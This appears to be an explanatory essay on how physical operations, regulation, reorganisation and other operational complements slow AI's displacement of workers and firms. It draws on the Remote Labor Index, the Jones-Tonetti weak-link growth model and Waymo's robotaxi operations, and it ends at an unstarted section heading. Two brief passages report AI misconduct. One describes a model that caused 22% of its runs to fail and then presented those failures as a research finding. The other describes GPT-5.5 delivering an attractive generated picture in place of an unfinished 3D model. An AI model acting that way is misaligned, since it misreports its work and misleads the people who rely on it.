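# How Far Operational Complements Slow AI's Displacement of Workers and Firms

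## The steps from AI capability to economic displacement

Operational complements are the activities and assets outside an artificial intelligence (AI) system that must be present before the system's work has economic value. A program that diagnoses a boiler fault from the owner's description earns nothing until a technician drives to the house with the right part. The technician, the van and the stock of parts are its operational complements. Researchers disagree about how long such complements can delay AI's effects on jobs and companies. Some forecasters expect mass job loss within a few years, and one such scenario, from the research firm Citrini, caused a stock market scare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects to take decades, for reasons they give in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

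Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that are often lumped together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and power chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Even then, every lawyer may still have a job, because displacement also depends on what firms do with their staff and what rivals do to those firms.

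### Complements, substitutes and the diffusion curve

Two goods are complements when having one makes the other more valuable, as with a printer and its ink. They are substitutes when one can replace the other, as email replaced most personal letters. The same AI system can be both. A program that books boiler repairs substitutes for the clerk who used to answer the phone and complements the technician, who may now visit more houses in a day.

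A shopkeeper who buys a card reader has adopted card payment. Diffusion is the spread of card readers through all the shops in the town, and it includes how much each shop uses them. A shop that takes one payment in fifty by card counts as an adopter but has hardly changed. Surveys of the share of US firms that use AI mostly measure adoption, regardless of how much each firm uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

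Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few shops buy card readers early, then most of the town switches within a few years as customers come to expect them and other shopkeepers see that they work. The last market stalls take much longer. In the simplest model, if s is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, s grows at a rate of k × s × (1 − s), where k is a constant that captures how easy the technology is to take up. Growth is slow at 5% because there are few users to copy, about five times faster at 50%, and slow again at 95% because few non-users are left. An operational complement can lower k, which delays the same result, or lower the ceiling on adoption, so that some of the work never moves to the machine. Early in the curve, the two effects look much the same in the data.

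### What can hold up each step

For a given task, the chain from capability to displacement runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can do the task in a test.
2. A product does the task reliably for real users.
3. A firm adopts the product.
4. The firm reorganises its work around the product.
5. The firm needs fewer paid hours for each unit of output.
6. People lose work, or a firm that fell behind loses its market.

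Many AI systems that do well in tests stall before they become reliable products. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only after someone has spotted the problem.

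Current models still fail, though less crudely. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models staff work from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and every output would have been sent back for revision or thrown out had a human submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as a finding about the models under study. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard.

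A model that scores 65% saves less than 65% of the hours, because a person still has to find and fix its mistakes. The time savings tend to come all at once, when the output becomes good enough to use without close checking. This had already happened with basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

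Once a reliable product exists, a firm still has to decide to buy it. Price, law, existing contracts and unawareness of the product all affect whether it does. A free website is available to anyone on the day it launches, but people need time to change their habits before they use it.

Reorganising a company around AI is harder than buying the software. If the boiler company gives each of its booking clerks a chatbot, they may write emails faster, but the company still needs all of them. To employ fewer clerks, it has to let the program book visits itself, put the technicians' calendars into a form that software can read, and decide who is responsible for a missed appointment. Much of what the clerks know, such as which customers have a difficult boiler and which technician dislikes the north side of town, is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because organisations hold so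 much unwritten knowledge, each sector, and sometimes each organisation, has to go through its own trial and error.

Total clerk hours may not fall even if each repair takes fewer of them. If cheaper booking brings in more customers, the company may keep its clerks busy. If it does not, managers can still choose not to replace clerks who leave, or move clerks to other work, before they dismiss anyone.

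Researchers disagree more deeply about whether displaced people will find other work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to shift towards whatever machines cannot yet do, including tasks that do not exist today, so that human labour keeps its value even as automation spreads. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, doubt that the past is a guide here. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do their next jobs. An AI system with general cognitive skills might learn the new job as fast as the worker does. Displaced workers' prospects would then depend largely on whether the new work requires more than cognition, for example because it must be done in person or because customers insist on dealing with a human.

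### Workers, firms and output

Workers are displaced when they lose paid work because a machine or program now does the task. Established firms are displaced when they lose business to entrants, new companies built around the technology. Both differ from output growth, which is the increase in what the economy produces. Output per person in the United States has grown roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which discusses the chance that AI will speed up this growth.

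Any one of these outcomes can change without the others. The boiler company may halve its booking staff and keep every customer, which hurts workers but not the firm. A new company with better software may take its customers and hire its technicians, so the firm closes but most of the jobs survive. Or the company may use the hours it saves to serve a new district, raising output without displacing anyone. Evidence about one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expected AI's overall economic effects to be gradual even though copywriters and translators had already suffered substantial job losses.

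### Five possible brakes, and other causes of delay

Five kinds of operational complement could slow the later steps of the chain:

- Physical operations: vehicles, depots, repairs and field crews, and whatever else has to happen at a particular place.
- Customer service: people who deal with customers when an automated system has failed them or made them angry.
- Emergencies: the staff and equipment that a firm keeps for rare peaks, such as a storm, when many customers need help at once.
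- Incumbents' assets: the networks, licences and customer trust that an established firm (an incumbent) owns and an entrant has to build or buy.
- Reorganisation: the redesign of jobs, processes and sometimes buildings that lets a firm gain from the technology.

Different operational complements protect different groups. Physical operations, customer service and emergencies limit how many paid hours a firm can cut. Incumbents' assets protect the firm but may not protect its employees, since a company with a secure market can cut staff without fear of losing customers to a newcomer. The need to reorganise delays job losses in existing firms, but may expose them to entrants that have no old arrangements to undo.

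Other things also slow AI's effects, and the delays they cause are easily attributed to complements. One way to isolate the role of complements is to imagine that the model never makes a mistake, the law permits its use, computing costs nothing and every manager knows what it can do. Any delay that remains comes from complements. The boiler would still need a technician, but nobody would need to check the program's bookings for errors.

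Some causes of delay fit more than one category. A taxi licence, for example, is both regulation and an asset of the company that holds it. But the distinction matters for forecasting because the causes fade at different speeds. A better model can remove unreliability in one release, and computing costs tend to fall. Regulation changes when legislators or agencies act, and ignorance fades as competitors and suppliers spread the news. Physical assets such as depots still have to be built, even when a better model is released.

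### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a useful measure of AI capability because it uses work that clients paid for instead of exam questions. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects. After filtering these and adding a few projects from other sources, they had 240, including 3D product models, animated advertisements, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects were very large.

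Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. An AI agent, a model that can carry out many steps on its own with software tools, receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

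In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six of 240 projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The failures were often basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Within eight months, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%. Anthropic announced a further model on November 9, 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 41.3%.

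| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Better models explain only part of the rise up to mid-2026. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the first agents had a budget of at most $30 per project, and *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that they had a time limit of one hour. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts. The better set-up hardly weakens the result as evidence about displacement, since a client who wanted the work done would also use the best set-up.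 Cost is a more serious qualification, because the spending cap for Fable 5 was $150 a project, not far below the $200 that the median project cost when a person did it.

The same researchers also tried to replace their human evaluators with an automated judge. It accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the humans had accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. To catch this, someone had to open the 3D file. At least for now, a client who buys such work from an agent still needs a person who can check it.

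The RLI covers only some of the work that people do on a computer. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, team projects, projects that require dealing with the client, and work whose results take time to appear. They covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Scale AI names customer service among the exclusions. These were sensible choices for a repeatable test, but they remove several of the complements that might slow displacement. The projects also come with a clear brief, and turning the client's wishes into one is a good part of the work in many jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, makes the related point that in most jobs using a computer is one task among many. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

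In February 2026, when the top score was about 4%, Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores would change how people work more than they would replace whole jobs. People would spend less time producing and more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems right for employees whose days include meetings, colleagues and vague requests, but it is less convincing for the freelancers who supplied the projects. Their clients buy a finished file, and a client who gets an equally good file from an agent has no infrastructure to build and little to reorganise.

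The best score on the RLI rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but AI's economic impact seems to Hong and colleagues to be growing more slowly than its test results. They attribute much of that gap to quality, because most output still can't be used without repair, and they expect much more economic impact as models produce usable work on more tasks. If they are right, the gap should narrow with each strong release. If complements are the main cause, it should close first in places like Upwork, where the finished file is the whole product, and stay wide in businesses with vans, call centres and licences even after the models' work is good enough.

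## Why output is limited by the tasks that are not automated

A boiler company with a flawless booking program still can't repair more boilers than its technicians can reach. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this logic to the whole economy. It treats production as a long list of essential tasks and calculates how much output rises when machines do more of them and people do the rest. An essential task that improves slowly is a weak link, because it limits total output however good the other tasks become. Many operational complements are weak links, and so is any office work that machines cannot yet do cheaply.

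### How the model works

The most important number in the model is σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is above 1, tasks can replace one another, much as a café that runs out of coffee can sell more tea. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two tasks, total output Y is

Y = (a₁ × Y₁^p + a₂ × Y₂^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

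Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and a₁ and a₂ are weights for their importance. The full model has many more tasks but combines them in the same way.

At σ = 0.5, p is −1. Suppose bookings and repairs each have a weight of 0.5, and the boiler company does one unit of each. Output is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/1) = 1. Doubling the bookings raises output to 1.33, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 1.82. Even with unlimited bookings, output can't exceed 2 unless the company does more repairs.

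Either a person or a machine can do a given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A machine that costs r an hour and does m units an hour costs r/m per unit. A person who earns w an hour and does n units an hour costs w/n per unit. Firms switch to the machine once r/m falls below w/n. For example, a clerk who earns $30 an hour and books ten visits an hour costs $3 a booking, so the company switches when a program can make bookings for less than $3. Better programs and higher wages both lead firms to automate more tasks.

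The company gains almost nothing at the moment of the switch, because the two costs are equal. The gain comes in later years, as the task improves at the machine's pace instead of the clerk's. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that if firms had never extended machines beyond the tasks automated by 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) up to 2023.

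These estimates depend on an uncertain count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and to estimate how far machines performed them in each decade, a step they call their "heroic measurement". The estimated automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation had actually happened at half that speed, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

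### The gain when tasks become free

Now suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, so that they cost nothing. Jones and Tonetti derive the effect on GDP as follows:

1. Call the automated tasks A and all the others B, with weights a and b. Then Y^p = a × A^p + b × B^p.
2. Because σ is below 1, p is negative. As A grows without limit, A^p shrinks to zero, so the new level of output is Y′ = b^(1/p) × B.
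3. In a competitive market, the share of GDP that went to B beforehand was b × (B/Y)^p. Raising this share to the power 1/p gives b^(1/p) × B/Y, which equals Y′/Y.
4. If the automated tasks had a share s of GDP, B had the share 1 − s. Since 1/p = −σ/(1 − σ), the gain is Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited free software would raise GDP by a factor of (1/0.98)^(0.3/0.7), a gain of 0.9%. At σ = 0.5, the gain would be 2%.

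Jones and Tonetti consider a more drastic example, in which all cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer becomes free. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this, a third of GDP, goes to such work. GDP would then rise by about 19% at σ = 0.3 (they put it at 18%) and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and it would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

| Tasks that become free | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
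|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, lower estimate | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work, higher estimate | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The higher estimate comes from the summer 2026 journal version of Jones's essay on AI and the economic future. In Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the journal's managing editor reports that, in the essay, replacing all cognitive labour automates 50% of economic inputs and raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2, and a 35% gain for the same automation at σ = 0.3.

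Much therefore depends on σ, which economists cannot observe directly at the level of tasks. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily firms swap labour for capital. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. One review of many studies gives an average of 0.3, and two recent papers give figures between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also look at the share of income that businesses pay for computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. We would expect a falling share if σ is below 1, but the fall doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6.

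Other economists who model AI and growth usually set σ higher, between 0.5 and 0.67 according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and Epoch AI's model uses 0.61. At 0.61, output would rise by 89% if cognitive work worth a third of GDP became free. Spread over twenty years, that adds about three percentage points to annual growth, while the 19% gain adds less than one. Weak links limit growth in both cases, but the larger increase would still be exceptional by historical standards.

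### How fast growth speeds up

These calculations assume that the list of automated tasks stays the same afterwards. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which the list keeps growing. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and the research improves machines until they take over further tasks.

The simulation has two versions. If machines keep improving as they have in US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result is best read as growth accelerating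 until the model stops being useful. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run US rate.

These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which carries a warning that "the numbers may change". In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast case reaches 13%, compared with just under 10% in the March version. Jones and Tonetti reissued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November, so the March figures may not match the latest ones.

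Growth in the very long run depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks. Growth explodes if AI eventually does everything, but if people must do 3% of tasks forever, it speeds up for decades and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower simulation, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from even decades of growth data which one we were in.

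The eventual slowdown is an example of Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some goods cheap, work that hardly becomes more productive gets relatively expensive and takes a larger share of spending. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they would leave for other jobs. As spending shifts towards such work, overall growth slows towards the rate at which that work improves. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this idea to AI and finds that the sectors hardest to improve could hold back growth even if machines generated new ideas.

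Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make the same point about demand. Double-digit growth requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and they doubt that people will. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, still more than double the usual rate. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the journal essay, also leaves room for a large acceleration, saying growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. Since June 30, 2026, Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

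### Losing work while GDP barely moves

The model predicts output, so a small predicted gain does not mean that few workers would be displaced. If AI did all the work now paid for as software, GDP would rise by about 1% at σ = 0.3, roughly what the US economy adds in six months. That rise would be hard to detect in national statistics, but everyone who earned a living from that work would have to find other work.

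In the model, a task's share of income is its weight times (Yᵢ/Y)^p, where Yᵢ is the amount of the task and Y is total output. Since p is negative, the share falls as the task becomes more abundant relative to total output. In the cognitive-work example at σ = 0.3, every 100 dollars of GDP grows to 119. The tasks that earned 33 of the original 100 dollars end up earning nothing, while the income of the other tasks rises 78%, from 67 dollars to 119.

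The formula gives a GDP gain of 19% even if every displaced cognitive worker stays out of work, because it keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed. If these workers retrained as technicians or carers, GDP would rise by more, but the extra workers would probably push down pay in those jobs. We therefore can't infer from the small GDP gain how many people would lose their jobs or how long they would be out of work.

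*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2026), describes how Jack Dorsey announced that his payments company, Block, would shrink from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. Jones argues that workers as a whole could still benefit under some conditions, through lower prices and the value of the tasks that remain bottlenecks. Those gains would do little for a former Block employee whose skills are no longer scarce.

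Weak links do not guarantee that workers keep their share of income. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve as firms use them and collect data. In the model, automation keeps advancing even when tasks are complements, and capital owners receive a growing share of income. The scarce input that earns more might also be a depot or land that workers do not own.

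The model has a single representative firm, so it leaves out competition between firms and cannot show whether the established boiler company or a new rival gets the extra repairs.

### What if people stop being the weak link?

Peter McCluskey, of the blog Bayesian Investor, expects weak links to keep limiting growth but thinks that few of them will be human labour after 2030. He predicts that robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. σ would then no longer matter much, since machines could multiply quickly wherever a shortage appeared. Jones and Tonetti's own model gives a similar result when machines can do everything, so most of the disagreement is about when that will happen.

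Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI to beat human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these are needed for growth. Much of the evidence comes from computer work, such as measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of how long a task AI can complete. McCluskey assumes that the trend carries over to physical work and that ordinary hardware engineering is the main remaining obstacle. But progress on computer tasks is weak evidence about how well a robot could rewire an old house. Even if a robot could do this in 2030, someone would still have to build millions of them and put them to work. McCluskey's criticism of the data is stronger, because they end between 2017 and 2023, too early to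 show much of what recent AI models can do.

McCluskey also questions the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti observe that firms have automated their remaining tasks gradually, with the last ones taking many decades. An AI system that learns many kinds of work at once might automate those last tasks much faster. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed because, when σ is below 1, a new essential task is one more weak link and can lower output. They instead treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

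This choice keeps the model simple but leaves out the new kinds of work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into, so the model can't settle their disagreement with those who doubt that people will make this move.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to Jones and Tonetti's January version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040. Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, but does not argue for a different σ. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The weak-link argument itself implies this, since Jones notes that weak links earn high returns. For example, a shortage of electricians makes a wiring robot more profitable.

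Coey also proposes treating AI agents as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. They would greatly speed up work that needs only a computer, but they can't fit a boiler part. Coey's suggestion that people and machines might do a bottleneck task together is more relevant to physical work. If a program works out which part a boiler needs before the technician leaves the depot, the technician makes fewer return trips, which eases the bottleneck without a robot.

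Coey's other doubts concern AI's effect on research. The model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development in particular. It also bases research productivity on decades when scientists had no AI tools. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this debate, cites a model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Coey admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model, and without those models it is hard to say how much each one would add.

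### Why the remaining tasks become more valuable

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, although most of its other parts worked. The accident helped to inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which multiplies the quality of all the tasks in a production process. If a job has ten tasks and each goes right 95% of the time, the whole job goes right about 60% of the time.

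If a machine does nine of the ten tasks perfectly, the job succeeds 95% of the time, and every failure comes from the last task. A skilled person is worth more at that task than before, because raising its success rate from 90% to 99% now adds nine percentage points to the whole job's success rate. If the other nine tasks still failed 5% of the time each, the same improvement would add fewer than six.

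The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied this theory to AI in a model where workers can move their time between tasks. A technician who no longer has to write reports can spend longer on difficult repairs and do them better. A machine then has to outperform that improved work to take over the repairs, so automating some tasks can make the next one harder to automate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes their result as automation that comes in lumps, and reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Automating a step benefits a firm more if AI can also do the steps next to it, so firms may gain little until AI is good enough to handle a whole run of them. In both models, a firm could change little for a long time and then automate several tasks at once.

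Jones uses radiologists to show how this can help workers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better. Today there are more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and Jones argues that automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay if people are still essential for the rest. Uber drivers, in contrast, could see their pay fall, because a self-driving car could take over every task in their job. At the boiler company, the technician is closer to the radiologist, at least for now, and a clerk who only books visits is closer to the driver.

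## Physical operations

Jones gave Uber drivers as an example of workers whose whole job a machine could take over. Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) now do that job in several US cities, so they are a good case for measuring how much physical complements slow displacement. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo first offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. By its own count, it gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. In February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its fleet of 3,000 vehicles gave over 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week.

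Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, though other counts range from 13 to 15. Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg estimates that total at least 3,600 vehicles. The table lists the larger fleets. Many of the figures are minimums, so the densities are approximate.

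| Area | Vehicles | Service area (km²) | Vehicles per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | 0.8 |
| Miami | 200 | 260 | 0.8 |

Growth has slowed in California, where Waymo has most of its cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the company's filings with the state regulator, that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. That is fast for a transport company but much slower than the fivefold rise in Waymo's total rides between 2024 and 2025.

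A shortage of cars does not seem to explain the slowdown, since Waymo had more driving capacity that summer than it could sell. Between the second and third quarters, its miles in California rose 18% while its rides fell 3%. Its cars drove 47.9% of their third-quarter miles with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or that Waymo was moving cars around to prepare new areas.

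### What a car needs without a driver

Four million miles a week across 3,000 vehicles is about 190 miles per vehicle per day. That uses much of an electric car's battery, so each car needs a charger roughly once a day. Someone also has to clean it and check it for damage. A human taxi driver does many chores like these, such as wiping the seat, noticing a soft tyre or taking the car home at night, as an unrecorded part of the job. Without a driver, they become paid jobs at a depot, and the company needs land for the depot close to its riders, with a strong enough electricity supply.

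A robotaxi company also has to obtain suitable vehicles and fit them with sensors. Waymo long relied on a modified Jaguar. In August 2026 it opened a new van, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Before Waymo starts in a new city, it has to map the streets in detail. When a car breaks down or stops in a bad place, a crew has to retrieve it.

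Collisions create work too, even minor ones. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter, about two a day, down from 291 the quarter before. The regulator counts any contact. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters the regulator has published in this format. Someone still has to inspect each car, and the claims go to the company and its insurers because there is no driver.

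In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also looks after the vehicles. Such contracts let an entrant expand without building every depot, but it has to share the income with an established firm.

### Remote assistance

When the software in a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, the car contacts a remote assistance agent, a person in an office who looks at the situation and gives advice. According to Waymo, agents answer specific requests, and the software can use or reject their advice. They do not watch the cars continuously. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo told Congress its remote staff had never moved a robotaxi in normal service on US roads, although some could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to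 10 miles an hour.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. They included a US team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time workers, so Waymo would have needed to employ about 300 agents, or one for every ten vehicles.

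How often the cars need help is harder to establish. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Markey asked seven self-driving companies and all of them refused to answer. Using California's data, Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter, which is about four for every 100 rides, or roughly 73 an hour. Even if there were still only 70 agents on duty, each would have had about one Californian stop an hour. Much of their time must go on requests from elsewhere, requests that don't count as stops, and being ready for moments when many cars need help at once, as in a blackout.

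There were 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. If that rate holds, Waymo will need more agents as its cars drive more miles, including the miles they drive empty. Two quarters are too few to show whether better software will lower the rate.

Remote assistance also moves work abroad. Half of Waymo's agents are overseas, including some in the Philippines, and these agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk, citing a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

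### Permits and the freeway ban

Regulators decide where self-driving cars may operate. In mid-August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Public rides in San Diego began about two weeks later. Waymo had evidently prepared for the San Diego launch before it had permission, so waiting for the permit probably delayed the launch more than getting the cars ready did.

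Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban covers Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

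It was the second such pause of the year. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled its software after more than a dozen cars had entered closed work zones. Weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then recovered to 357,000 in September after freeway access returned. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the pause, though the data don't establish that the pause caused it. If it did, Waymo lost about an eighth of its rides when it left the freeways. The cars kept running on ordinary streets, as they do now. The Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that they can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and it has given no date.

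Neither pause is good evidence that operational complements slow displacement much. If the model never made a mistake and the law permitted its use, the freeway ban would disappear, but the need for depots, chargers and cleaners would remain. The ban does show that a product can work for millions of rides and still have rare failures serious enough to close part of its market.

### What happens to drivers

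If a full-time human driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California equal the work of about 4,500 drivers, most of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. This is an upper limit on the jobs displaced, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

Such a loss would be hard to spot in employment statistics. Most ride-hail drivers are self-employed, so payroll surveys leave them out. Many also drive part time, and a driver who gets fewer requests may earn less per hour or work fewer hours without losing a job. Trips and hourly earnings in San Francisco and Los Angeles would be a better early sign than the number of drivers.

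Under the same assumption, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides in February would have kept about 5,000 full-time drivers busy. Waymo had roughly 300 remote agents. Its post gives no count of cleaners, mechanics and recovery crews, but if each of its 3,000 cars needed an hour of hands-on work a day, that would be about 525 full-time jobs. At three hours a car, it would be nearly 1,600, and the total including remote agents would still be under 1,900. Physical operations therefore do little to preserve the total amount of work once a robotaxi is on the road. They matter more for how quickly a company can deploy robotaxis.

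Delivery drivers have more protection because they have to collect the meal from the restaurant and carry it up the stairs. A self-driving car does neither, so the customer would have to come down to meet it.

### Shops with an AI manager

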